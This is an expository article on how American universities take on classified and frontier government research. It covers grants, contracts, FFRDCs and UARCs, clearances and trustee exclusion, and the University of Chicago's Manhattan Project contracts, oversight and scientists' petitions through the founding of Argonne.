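# Universities and government in classified and frontier research, from the Manhattan Project to AI

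## The parties, the agreements and the kinds of secrecy

American universities have done secret research for the federal government on a large scale since 1940. Some of that work was done on campus, but much of it was done in laboratories that the government owned and a university managed, such as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Many universities later gave up their own classified laboratories. More recently, universities have joined government laboratories and AI companies in research on advanced AI. These arrangements differ in who pays, who is in charge and who may know about the work, and the differences often depend on the wording of an agreement or a security rule.

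### The four parties

A university acts through a governing board of trustees or regents, and through a president and a vice president for research who answer to that board. Professors propose and lead the research, but the university signs the agreements.

The funding agency is the part of the government that pays a university for research, such as the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation.

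A national laboratory is one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. Outside contractors run 16 of them. Los Alamos, one of the largest, works mainly on nuclear weapons. It spent $4.1 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026).

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each company owns its models and decides who may use or study them. Most of its secrets are trade secrets, which it keeps for commercial reasons and which are not part of the government's classification system.

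### Forms of agreement

Under a grant, an agency supports research that a professor has proposed, such as an astronomer's study of distant galaxies funded by the National Science Foundation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the federal rule on contractors and classified information, distinguishes a grant from a purchase of goods or services for the government's own use. If the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work, it uses a cooperative agreement instead.

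Under a research contract, the government buys specified research. During the Second World War, it paid the University of Chicago under such contracts to work on the atomic bomb.

A management contract covers a whole laboratory, which the government owns and the contractor runs with its own employees. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). Sometimes a university works through a separate company. The University of Chicago ran Argonne National Laboratory in its own name until 2007, when UChicago Argonne, LLC took over.

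A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, joins a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Despite its name, it is not a cooperative agreement. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property but no money, while the partner may contribute any of these and money. For example, a company might lend engineers and software to a national laboratory that supplies scientists and computer time.

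A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together, usually without binding anyone to pay. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI testing body, now called CAISI, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to their new models.

A lease or tenancy gives one party the use of another's land or building. Stanford University owns the land under SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and leases it to the Department of Energy. Stanford manages the laboratory under a separate contract. A landlord without such a contract would have only as much say over the research as the lease gave it.

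Many kinds of agreement can cover secret work. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires access to classified information. A lease between two contractors can fall under the same security rules if it requires such access. The document itself need not contain classified information, so a university may be free to show outsiders the terms of a secret project without revealing its content, unless some other restriction covers the document.

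### Two kinds of laboratory that universities run

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, meets a long-term research need that an agency cannot meet as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives these centers unusual access to government data, including other companies' proprietary data. In return, they must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their affairs to the agencies that sponsor them. They may not use their privileged position to compete with private firms.

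The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, but the agency can renew it after a review, and renewals can go on for decades. In the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) points out that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs. Universities run only some of them; industrial firms and nonprofit corporations such as RAND run others. Together, the centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4% of it federal money.

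The government is rewriting its procurement rules, first through interim texts and then through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The interim version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) moves the FFRDC provisions from section 35.017 to a new subpart, 35.4.

A university affiliated research center, or UARC, is a Defense Department institution, and Gallo counts 15 of them. Each must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for other public and private work. In fiscal 2023 federal agencies committed $355,000 to one center and $963 million to another. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) became a UARC in 1995, and its work includes missile systems and cyber operations. The Massachusetts Institute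 of Technology has one laboratory of each type, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*. Its Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951, is an FFRDC, and its Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, founded in 2002, is a UARC.

Accounts differ on how closely the Pentagon supervises the UARCs. Gallo, relying on a 2018 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), writes that the sponsor must approve every piece of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract but exercises only policy and contract oversight over a UARC. The Department of Defense states that the sponsor approves all work at both. The department's account is later, since its page lists a center founded in 2023, so the practice may have changed, but the department is also describing its own oversight.

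Even an FFRDC's sponsor, which has the power to approve the center's work, may not know how well that work is going. Gallo cites a 2022 GAO finding that the Pentagon office in charge of FFRDC policy had no yearly access to information on the centers' performance. By contrast, three think tanks argued in 2013 that Department of Energy officials double-checked decisions that laboratory managers should have made themselves.

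### Levels of secrecy

Most university research is open. Federal policy keeps fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, free of controls unless the government classifies it. The table lists the more restricted levels, largely as the Code of Federal Regulations defines them.

| Level | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Ordinary publishable research | Anyone |
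| Controlled unclassified information | Information that the government holds, or that others hold for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect | People with a lawful government purpose; no clearance needed |
| Confidential | Information whose release could damage national security | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Secret | The same, where the damage could be serious | As above, with a clearance at this level |
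| Top Secret | The same, where the damage could be exceptionally grave | As above, with a clearance at this level |
| Restricted Data | Data on atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate energy | At the Department of Energy, people with a "Q" or "L" authorization and a need to know |

Restricted Data is also classified information and carries the same three grades. The law treats this nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment it exists until the government removes it from the category, whereas a war plan or a radar design becomes secret only when an authorized official decides to classify it. A Q authorization gives access to all three grades of Restricted Data. An L authorization gives access to only the Confidential grade, along with some Secret information of other kinds.

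### Clearances, and who must hold them

A personal clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. Before seeing any, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and someone who already has the information must determine that the holder needs it for the job. Investigators look into the applicant's past over what the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) calls "a sufficient period of a person's life". Non-citizens can receive at most a limited authorization for Confidential or Secret material, which constrains university departments that recruit internationally.

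The institution also needs a facility clearance, which applies to the organization rather than a building. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a university cannot apply for one itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and there must be a legitimate government need. The university must not be under too much foreign ownership, control or influence. It needs a clearance even if only its subcontractors will see classified material. Storing that material requires further approval, so a university can hold a facility clearance but keep no classified documents on campus, with its researchers reading them elsewhere.

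The University of Michigan held such a clearance until 2011, when the last projects that needed it ended. In 2019 the Office of Naval Research sponsored its reinstatement for two engineering projects, according to *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* (Hu, 2019). Hu, then vice president for research, told the board that the researchers needed classified information but that their work would lead to publishable results. A project can thus use secret information and still produce open results. Other universities avoid classified work. The University of New Hampshire, for example, declines to support it on campus because it considers open exchange of knowledge a core value, according to its *Classified Work* policy.

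Three officials must always hold clearances, although one person may fill more than one of the posts. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the operation and must stay fully informed of the classified work. The facility security officer directs the protective measures, and a third official runs a program against insider threats. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* let the government either require clearances for others with power over the institution or its classified contracts, or allow the governing board to formally exclude them from classified information by resolution.

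Trustees are the obvious candidates for exclusion from access to classified information. A parallel rule for nuclear licensees, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, lists "regents, or trustees" among those whom a board may exclude by name. The University of California's *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026) excluded six regents in July 2026, and five of the six voted for it. Under the required wording, the board must affirm both that the excluded person will not have access to classified information and that the person holds no position from which to harm the institution's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. The second statement is odd to make about a member of the body with final authority over the university, and it makes sense only if the board has delegated its authority over classified matters.

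Michigan's board delegated this authority in a 2019 resolution to a committee of five with Secret clearances, including the president and one regent. In April 2026, the board approved a committee of seven with Top Secret clearances, acting between meetings because of an "imminent deadline", according to Kinsey (2026), in *Report of Emergency Action Taken*. That version made the chair of the regents the senior management official. A month later, at the direction of a federal security official, Lupia (2026) proposed another version in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection*. It gave the role to the president and put the board's chair and vice chair on the committee. Neither document explains the change. The reason may be that the federal definition requires the senior management official to be an employee of the institution,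 and an elected regent ordinarily is not.

Hu's 2019 text still let excluded regents receive unclassified briefings and vote on contracts that related to classified work but contained no classified information. The two 2026 texts, which amend a resolution of January 2025, do not repeat those provisions.

### Oversight and disclosure

Oversight is the power of someone outside the research team to review the work and change or stop it. Disclosure occurs when information about the work or its terms reaches people who are not party to it. Either can exist without the other, though public argument tends to conflate them.

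The Arizona Board of Regents' *Contracts Involving Classified Material* (1983) provides for oversight without disclosure. At least one regent obtains a clearance and reviews classified material on the board's behalf. If that regent objects to a project, the board may act on the objection, and the public may never learn that the project existed. Disclosure without oversight is just as common. Anyone can look up what Los Alamos spends in a year, but knowing the figure gives them no power over the laboratory. The federal statistics that report this figure only partly disclose other spending, placing $503 million at FFRDCs under agencies they do not list, in part for security reasons.

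Under these definitions, the "full disclosure" that an FFRDC owes its sponsor is a means of oversight, not disclosure, because the sponsor is a party to the work.

Oversight of classified work often covers only security. Federal officials regularly inspect a cleared university, sometimes unannounced, and the university must inspect itself at least once a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these reviews establish whether the university is protecting classified information, not whether the research is wise or whether a university should be doing it. Michigan's committee similarly has authority over decisions about the security of the university's access to classified information. Its members could presumably turn down a contract if the university could not protect the classified information involved, but the resolutions do not require them to judge a weapons project on its merits.

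Five questions bring out how one arrangement differs from another:

1. Who pays, and on what terms? A grant leaves the researcher more freedom than a contract does.
2. Who owns the facility and the results? The owner of the building, the manager of the laboratory and the owner of a discovery may be three different bodies.
3. Who in the university may know the content of the work? The answer can be a handful of cleared people who do not include most of the board.
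4. Who can refuse the work or stop it, and on what grounds?
5. What do outsiders learn, and when? A contract that becomes public before the work begins leaves time to object, and one that emerges from an archive decades later does not.

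## How the University of Chicago took on the atomic bomb contracts, 1941–1946

Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. That changed in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee. At its first meeting, the committee decided to contract with universities and companies for research instead of doing it with its own staff. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The University of Chicago's work on the atomic bomb began under one of these research contracts.

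### The OSRD contract

By mid-1946 the Office of Scientific Research and Development had spent more than $536 million on research (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,500 contracts, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). Ten states received about 90% of the money. The staff of its director, Vannevar Bush, cared most about speed, so they favored institutions that already had most of the people and equipment a project needed. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, 78% of the country's top physicists had taken part in the agency's research.

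A university that signed an OSRD contract agreed only to investigate a stated problem and submit a final report by a set date. It did not have to deliver a working device, and the government did not tell it how to proceed. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Researchers usually started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Although the government was formally buying research, the scientists had much of the freedom that a grant would have given them.

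OSRD reimbursed the project's costs and added an allowance for overhead, the shared costs such as heating, building upkeep and bookkeeping that no single project causes. The principle is usually summarized as "no gain, no loss", meaning that the university should neither profit from war work nor have to pay for it from its own funds. Government payment of overhead was new at the time. Gross and Sampat see overhead payments and patent policy as the agency's two main ways of winning over institutions that were wary of government work.

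OSRD had two standard patent clauses. Under the "long form", the contractor decided whether to patent an invention and owned any patent it obtained, while the government received a free license for military use. OSRD wrote it after several companies refused to sign contracts that left every patent decision to the government. Under the "short form", a government official decided whether to apply for a patent and who would own it. OSRD used the short form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, as it did at the big university laboratories for radar and rockets.

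The first contracts for atomic research used the long form. According to the 1946 volume on patents by the Manhattan District, the Army organization that later ran the project, Roosevelt ordered officials in the summer of 1942 to control the project through patents as far as they could. Officials then began converting the long-form contracts to the short form, backdating the change to the day each contract began, so contractors gave up rights they had already secured. The purpose was control more than income, since a patent's owner can decide who uses the invention. By the end of 1946 the Army's patent staff had logged 5,600 inventions.

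OSRD's specialist sections proposed new research, the committee voted on the proposals each week, and Bush made the final decision. This oversight covered only whether the research would help the war and whether the institution could do it well. When the committee's leaders disagreed about whether nuclear fission had any military value, they consulted a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in the research. The group recommended a "strongly intensified effort". OSRD let each university decide whether it should do such work at all.

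OSRD's projects produced nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles. In related studies, Gross and Sampat found lasting effects on what Americans invented and where, including the growth of new centers of high-tech industry. They also credit the agency with creating the template for later federal research contracts. The agency's methods included paying for rival approaches to the same problem, consulting the military throughout, and following new devices through production and into combat.

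Gross and Sampat are cautious about copying the OSRD model. OSRD had an effectively unlimited budget, and it recruited scientists whose friends and relatives were going to war. It also relied on basic research that others had done before the war. Some of the best evidence about the agency comes from people who ran it and had reasons to describe it favorably. Gross and Sampat think the model is most useful in an acute emergency that raises many research problems at once, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

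### Why Compton chose Chicago

By the end of 1941 physicists knew of two materials that might power an atomic bomb. One was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. The other was plutonium, an element that chemists at the University of California had discovered a year earlier. Plutonium forms when common uranium absorbs neutrons. To make enough of it, scientists would have to build a nuclear reactor, which they called a "pile", and then extract traces of plutonium from intensely radioactive uranium. Six days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush put Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate and the chairman of Chicago's physics department, in charge of this work.

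The researchers were scattered among Chicago, Columbia, Princeton, Berkeley and other places, and Compton wanted most of them together. His assistant Norman Hilberry later explained in *Those early days as we remember them* that behind a single barrier of secrecy, the senior scientists could talk freely with one another, as they were used to doing at a university. Compton first considered taking over an industrial laboratory, but every suitable one was already busy with war work.

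Berkeley seemed the best university at which to bring the research groups together, mainly because nobody could move the giant magnets of its cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, but scientists and administrators on the East Coast rejected it. On January 24, 1942, Compton decided to bring the Princeton and Columbia groups to his own campus in Chicago. According to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*, he later said that 75% of his advisers had recommended against Chicago, but that he "felt greater confidence" of finishing the job there.

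The Army's history of the Chicago laboratory (Manhattan District, 1946) gives more practical reasons for the choice: the city's distance from the coasts, the university's available buildings, the supply of physicists and chemists in the Midwest, and a housing shortage less severe than elsewhere. These reasons are sensible, but the Army wrote them down almost five years after the decision, and they do not explain why most of Compton's advisers disagreed with him. Compton's own explanation suggests that he chose Chicago largely because he trusted himself to get things done there. By the time the Army took over the research in 1943, the staff and equipment were already in Chicago, and moving them would have made little economic sense.

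The university agreed to manage the laboratory's finances and business affairs, while Compton supervised the science. He was both the government's choice to lead the project and a senior professor at the university, which held the contract.

### From OSRD to the Army

Compton named the new organization the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab. Its first contract with OSRD was OEMsr-410. In early May 1942 the lab had a staff of 153, including about 20 high-school boys. On December 2, 1942, a team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile beneath the stands of Stagg Field, the university's disused football stadium.

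From August 1942 the Army's Manhattan District coordinated the work and pushed ahead with building factories, while OSRD continued to supervise the research. OSRD handed over its fission research on May 1, 1943, after spending about $19 million on it through some 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors. On the same day the university entered into a new contract with the Army, W-7401-eng-37, to develop piles for making plutonium and plants for separating it. As before, the government would reimburse all the university's costs, and the university would make no profit. A second contract, effective the same day, covered the operation of a pilot plant in Tennessee.

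| Contract | Period | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEMsr-410, with OSRD | 1942 to April 1943 | Research on piles and plutonium | Part of OSRD's $19 million for fission |
| W-7401-eng-37, with the Army | May 1943 to June 1946 | Research and development at Chicago | $27,933,134.83 |
| W-7405-eng-39, with the Army | May 1943 to June 1945 | Operation of the Oak Ridge pilot plant | About $12.3 million, including costs from March 1943 |
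| 31-109-eng-38, with the Army | From July 1946 | Continued research in Chicago | About $2.8 million by the end of 1946 |

The three Army contracts had cost about $43 million in total by the end of 1946. Under the last one, the Met Lab became Argonne National Laboratory but continued the same research with almost the same staff.

### Why a university ran a plant in Tennessee

Compton had first planned to build the experimental pile and a chemical separation plant on the Chicago campus. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee in charge of the atomic program agreed in the fall of 1942 that a populous area was not the safest place for them. The committee favored putting the pile in the Argonne Forest, about 20 miles southwest of the campus, and the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the buildings at Argonne were not ready until early 1943, and Fermi's team built the first pile on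 campus.

The Oak Ridge plant, called Clinton Laboratories, was meant to make small amounts of plutonium for research, test the methods planned for the much larger works at Hanford, Washington, and train people to work there. The chemical company du Pont designed and built it for a fee of one dollar. Du Pont was a more obvious choice than a university to run it, but the company already had to build and run Hanford, and the Army did not want to depend on one contractor for the entire plutonium program (Manhattan District, 1946). The university's Met Lab had also directed most of the research on plutonium.

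Du Pont also had doubts about the design. Nobody had built such a plant before, and the company was reluctant to take responsibility for whether it would work. The Army therefore gave the Met Lab's staff the power to approve every feature of the design. The Chicago scientists lacked industrial experience, so du Pont lent them some of its technical staff.

The university took no fee, but it obtained two protections. The first was against lawsuits. Because nobody could predict the results of the experiments, the government promised to pay any final court judgment against the university arising from the work. Roosevelt approved this promise under his wartime powers. The promise extended "no gain, no loss" from ordinary expenses to accidents and gave the university less financial reason to examine the risks.

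The second protection was a fixed payment for overhead, equal to 20% of direct wages and salaries and never less than $30,500 a month. Salaries at the plant came to $6,842,000, so the payment would have been roughly $1.37 million. A flat rate is simple to administer, but it fits the principle of "no gain, no loss" only loosely, because the university would gain if its real overhead was lower than the payment. Du Pont had to return any administrative allowances it did not spend, but the Manhattan District does not mention such a condition in its account of Chicago's terms.

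For security reasons, the Army did not want the university's name linked with Oak Ridge. Clinton Laboratories was never incorporated, but Tennessee allowed it to operate as if it were. Local people could see the plant without learning that a university ran it. The laboratories' staff grew from 236 in August 1943 to 1,513 in June 1944.

The pile started up on November 4, 1943, and the plant was delivering plutonium by February 1944. The university ran the plant until July 1, 1945, when the Monsanto Chemical Company took over its operation and the outstanding claims and obligations. According to the Army, the Chicago group had finished its assignment and wanted to return to academic work. The university continued to run the laboratory in Chicago, where the work was closer to ordinary research.

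### The money and the campus

The main Army contract lasted 38 months and cost about $735,000 a month. Of the total, $647,671.80, or about 2%, went to construction and remodeling, and the remaining $27.3 million went to operating the laboratory. The government paid for at least another $2.1 million of construction through other contracts and purchase orders. Including that sum, construction took about 9% of the combined total. The Army's summary does not fully break down the operating costs, but at Oak Ridge more than half went to salaries.

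The laboratory eventually occupied about 205,000 square feet of campus buildings. It began with part of Eckhart Hall, the cyclotron room and space under the stadium stands. Students at first had classes in Eckhart and the adjoining Ryerson Laboratory, but the university later withdrew almost entirely from both. It moved some displaced activities into a student clubhouse, a fraternity house and the Museum of Science and Industry. An old ice house and stables became laboratories for metallurgy and health research.

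The university leased its campus tennis courts to the government for one dollar as the site of a new chemistry building. The War Department rented 1,088 acres of the Argonne Forest from the local forest preserve district, also for one dollar, for the duration of the war plus one year. The government also leased an armory from the State of Illinois. At 188,000 square feet, it was nearly as large as all the campus space combined.

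The university also bought goods and services for the government. For example, it hired subcontractors to alter buildings under Army supervision. Other universities dealt with the Army directly, and some supplied the Met Lab. Iowa State College made uranium metal, and the University of Michigan prepared pure chemicals for research on separating plutonium.

The laboratory's staff peaked at 2,008 in July 1944. The wider Metallurgical Project, which included branches elsewhere, employed more than 5,000 people at one point, according to Hilberry.

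The university earned no fee under its "no gain" contracts, but they helped it assemble an outstanding group of physical scientists. After the war it set up new research institutes that brought together the people and resources the bomb project had left on campus, according to Martin's *The Simple and Courageous Course*. Robert Maynard Hutchins, the president who oversaw this, was one of the country's fiercest critics of science.

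### What the university's leaders knew

After war broke out in Europe in 1939, Hutchins offered the government the university's full resources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Maynard Hutchins*. When the Met Lab needed more room, Hutchins's vice president, Emery Filbey, reportedly told Compton that the university would turn itself "inside out if necessary" and that victory mattered more than the university's own survival. These statements show that the administration supported the laboratory, but not what it knew about the laboratory's purpose.

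The cover name helped keep that purpose from other people on campus. The university had been trying to establish a real metallurgical laboratory since 1936, so a wartime program on metals surprised nobody. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, released in August 1945, calls the laboratory "cryptically named", but the name worked because it was so ordinary. It gave professors a plausible explanation for the guards, new buildings and unfamiliar colleagues they could see.

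Laboratory staff could not discuss their work with other university employees or their families. Compton arranged a security clearance for his wife, Betty, because he wanted to talk over important problems with her. According to the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab*, she was the exception among the spouses.

Accounts differ on how much Hutchins knew. Robert Rosner, a Chicago physicist interviewed for WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?*, thinks Hutchins "might have had some vague notion" and that the vagueness was probably intentional. Rosner was judging in retrospect, though, and other evidence suggests that the leadership may have known more. In his memoir, Compton explained why he had not asked Hutchins for permission to start the pile under the stadium: "The only answer he could have given would have been no". Compton evidently believed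 that Hutchins was entitled to be asked and would have understood enough to refuse. This evidence is indirect, since Compton could have planned to describe the danger without mentioning a bomb.

At least one administrator knew by the spring of 1945 that the work was for a weapon. That April the student newspaper, the *Chicago Maroon*, published an article on the university's Nobel laureates that briefly mentioned Compton's research on atomic energy. Military officers collected copies from across campus overnight and had the printing plates destroyed. The editor, a puzzled freshman named Abe Krash, recalled in 2017 that an administrator told him a few days later that the university was helping to develop a "great new weapon".

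Lawrence Kimpton, who later succeeded Hutchins as head of the university, was the laboratory's chief administrative officer from 1943 to 1945. He and others with access to the laboratory could have told Hutchins a good deal, but it is unclear whether they did.

The trustees hardly appear in these accounts. Someone with authority had to accept the contracts and lease out university land, so the board or its officers presumably approved the business terms. They could have done so without knowing what the laboratory was making. At the University of California, which held the contract for Los Alamos, only the finance officer, Robert Underhill, knew the project was building an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Government Official*.

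The stadium experiment is the clearest example of how this affected oversight. Compton, who led the project, decided alone that the university did not need to be consulted about running the world's first reactor on its campus, in the middle of a large city. The mayor did not know about it either, and nobody outside the project was in a position to stop it. Fermi's team had prepared cadmium rods that could absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. The experiment went well, and Rosner believes that the public was never in danger, but he is not sure that the scientists fully understood this at the time.

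### What the Army supervised

The Army opened its Chicago Area Office in August 1942 to lease property and supervise construction. When the Army took over the research in May 1943, the office also became responsible for administering the university's contract and related ones. At first, a captain ran it with a handful of employees. By July 1945 it had 243 employees, or about one for every six people at the laboratory.

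Much of this supervision concerned property, payments, subcontracts and security, but the Army also controlled the direction of the research. By February 1945, Hanford was producing plutonium and needed little help from Chicago. Many of the laboratory's scientists wanted to begin longer-term research, which they considered important to the nation, but General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan District, had no authority to spend money on distant goals. That month he limited the laboratory to supporting Hanford, helping Los Alamos and doing some restricted research. By March every division except the health staff had lost at least a fifth of its employees.

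Groves could narrow the research or end parts of it because he controlled both the money and the mission. The university had no comparable power over the program. It could presumably have declined to renew its contract, but its administrators had agreed to manage the business side and leave the science to Compton.

The scientists themselves pushed hardest for health protections. They discussed radiation exposure, waste and contaminated water at a conference in April 1942, and Compton created a health division that July. This was valuable, but the laboratory was checking itself, and no independent body could overrule it.

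### The scientists who objected

As the pace of work slowed in 1945, the Chicago scientists had more time to think about what the bomb would do. Germany, whose bomb program they had feared, surrendered in May. Smith (1976), in *Case study*, calls the unrest that followed "the ferment at the Met Lab". The unrest led to a committee report, an opinion poll and a petition, all before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

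The Franck Report came from a committee that Compton appointed to study the bomb's social and political consequences. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the committee. Its seven members included Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the uranium program, and Joyce Stearns, then the laboratory's director.

In its report, finished on June 11, the committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because other countries knew the basic science and could build their own bombs within a few years. No defense would offer enough protection, so safety would depend on an international agreement to control atomic weapons. Such an agreement would require trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island,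 before representatives of many nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could then consider using the bomb, provided that its allies and the American public supported doing so.

Franck and Compton took the report to Washington and left it at the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Two of the four scientists on the panel advising it, Compton and Fermi, came from the Metallurgical Project. On June 16 the panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee kept to its recommendation.

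The panel asked what would make Japan surrender, while Franck's committee was mainly concerned with what would happen among the great powers afterward. Even if the panel was right about Japan, a surprise attack might still have made an arms race more likely.

On July 12, Farrington Daniels, who had recently succeeded Stearns as director of the laboratory, polled its scientists at Compton's request. He offered five choices and received 150 answers.

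| Choice | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% |
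| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 2% |

The most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also the most ambiguous, because it could have meant an explosion over an empty area or an attack on a military target. If those who chose it had an attack in mind, 61% accepted attacking Japan at the outset. But 83% wanted some kind of demonstration before any full use of the bomb. Compton reported the result to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, on July 24 and said he also preferred the leading choice. The poll did not change the plans for the attack.

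**Szilard's petition.** Szilard wanted to appeal directly to President Harry Truman. His first draft, dated July 3, opposed using the bomb in strong moral terms, and he softened it to attract more signatures. In the final version, dated July 17, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved before deciding.

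Szilard agreed to send the petition through official channels. Compton forwarded it to Nichols on July 24, and Nichols sent it to Groves on July 25, the same day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb. Groves held the petition until August 1 and then passed it to Stimson's office, where it remained. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference and almost certainly never saw it.

The scientists knew far more about the bomb than most officials or members of Congress, but had no power over how the government would use it. Secrecy rules prevented them from taking their case to the public. They could appeal only through the Army, which was preparing the attack and could delay a petition by holding on to it. The university held the contract they worked under but had no formal role in answering any of the three documents.

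The objections had more effect after the war, when the scientists could speak in public. Many of them campaigned to end military control of atomic research, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. At the end of that year the commission took over the Manhattan District's responsibilities, including the contract with the University of Chicago.

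## How universities came to manage government laboratories

Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission keep the wartime contractors rather than replacing them with civil servants. The commission's successor, the Department of Energy (DOE), still uses contractors to run nearly all of its laboratories.

### How a management contract works

In 1951 the commission compared its contractors to the branch offices of an industrial company (DOE, 2025), a comparison that still fits fairly well. The contractor ran the operation, while the commission set the objectives and kept the controls it needed over security, safety and spending.

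The government owns or controls the site, buildings and equipment, and decides the laboratory's purpose. Department of Energy officials assign the work, and the contractor may work for others only as the contract allows. For example, the department's contract with the University of California for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory requires the university to "accomplish the missions and programs assigned" by the department. The university's scientists can propose research and argue about methods, but this wording gives the university no power to replace a program it dislikes.

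The contractor employs the staff. About 100,000 people work for DOE's management contractors, compared with about 14,000 for the department itself. When a new contractor takes over, most of the staff stay at the site and change employers, so the department is unusually concerned with their pensions. It also generally wants the contractor to be a separate company that only runs the laboratory, with a guarantee from its parent organizations, so universities often manage laboratories through limited liability companies.

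The department pays all allowable costs, as GAO's *National Laboratories* (1999) explains. The contractor writes checks on a special bank account, and the Treasury covers them overnight. The contractor may also earn a fee. For a laboratory, officials must first decide whether any fee is appropriate, and they can normally offer no more than 75% of what they would offer for running another kind of site, such as a factory. DOE's guide recommends that the whole fee depend on performance, which officials grade every year.

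Good grades can also earn extra time. Under an "award term" clause, a five-year contract can grow to 20 years. In one of the guide's sample clauses, two consecutive top ratings add two years, and a year rated "Good" takes one away. When the term ends, the department can invite bids or extend the contract without competition. DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* states a preference for open competition but leaves each case to the secretary of energy. Stanford has run SLAC since 1962 and has never had to compete for the contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons arm, has extended a Honeywell subsidiary's contract for Sandia National Laboratories by up to 10 years, through April 2037, without seeking other bids. According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*, the extension could be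 worth about $63.55 billion.

The government bears most of the liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, it indemnifies contractors against claims from the public after a nuclear accident, much as it had promised to pay court judgments against Chicago during the war. Under a federal rule that Chan Robles reproduces, officials don't count these indemnified risks as the contractor's when they set its fee, so contractors that bear little risk also receive small fees.

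From the late 1980s, Congress's auditors criticized the Department of Energy (DOE) for not holding its contractors accountable. DOE responded with a rule that made them liable for negligence, but later rewrote much of it. It now also uses a contract clause that takes away some or all of a contractor's fee for specified failures. A contractor that performs badly can also lose the contract.

Universities remain the most common managers. A university or its research foundation is the contractor, or a member of the contracting company, at 11 of the 16 national laboratories that contractors run (DOE, 2026).

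### Argonne after 1946

Chicago's wartime laboratory had no obvious future in 1945. Much of it occupied either campus buildings that the university wanted back or temporary structures that would soon have to be removed. *Argonne's early history* (Furney, 1951) describes how the Army appointed a committee of leading Midwestern scientists, which first met on December 2, 1945. The committee proposed a permanent laboratory that Chicago would operate under contract and other universities in the region would help guide. Representatives of those universities approved the plan in May 1946, and Argonne National Laboratory opened on July 1.

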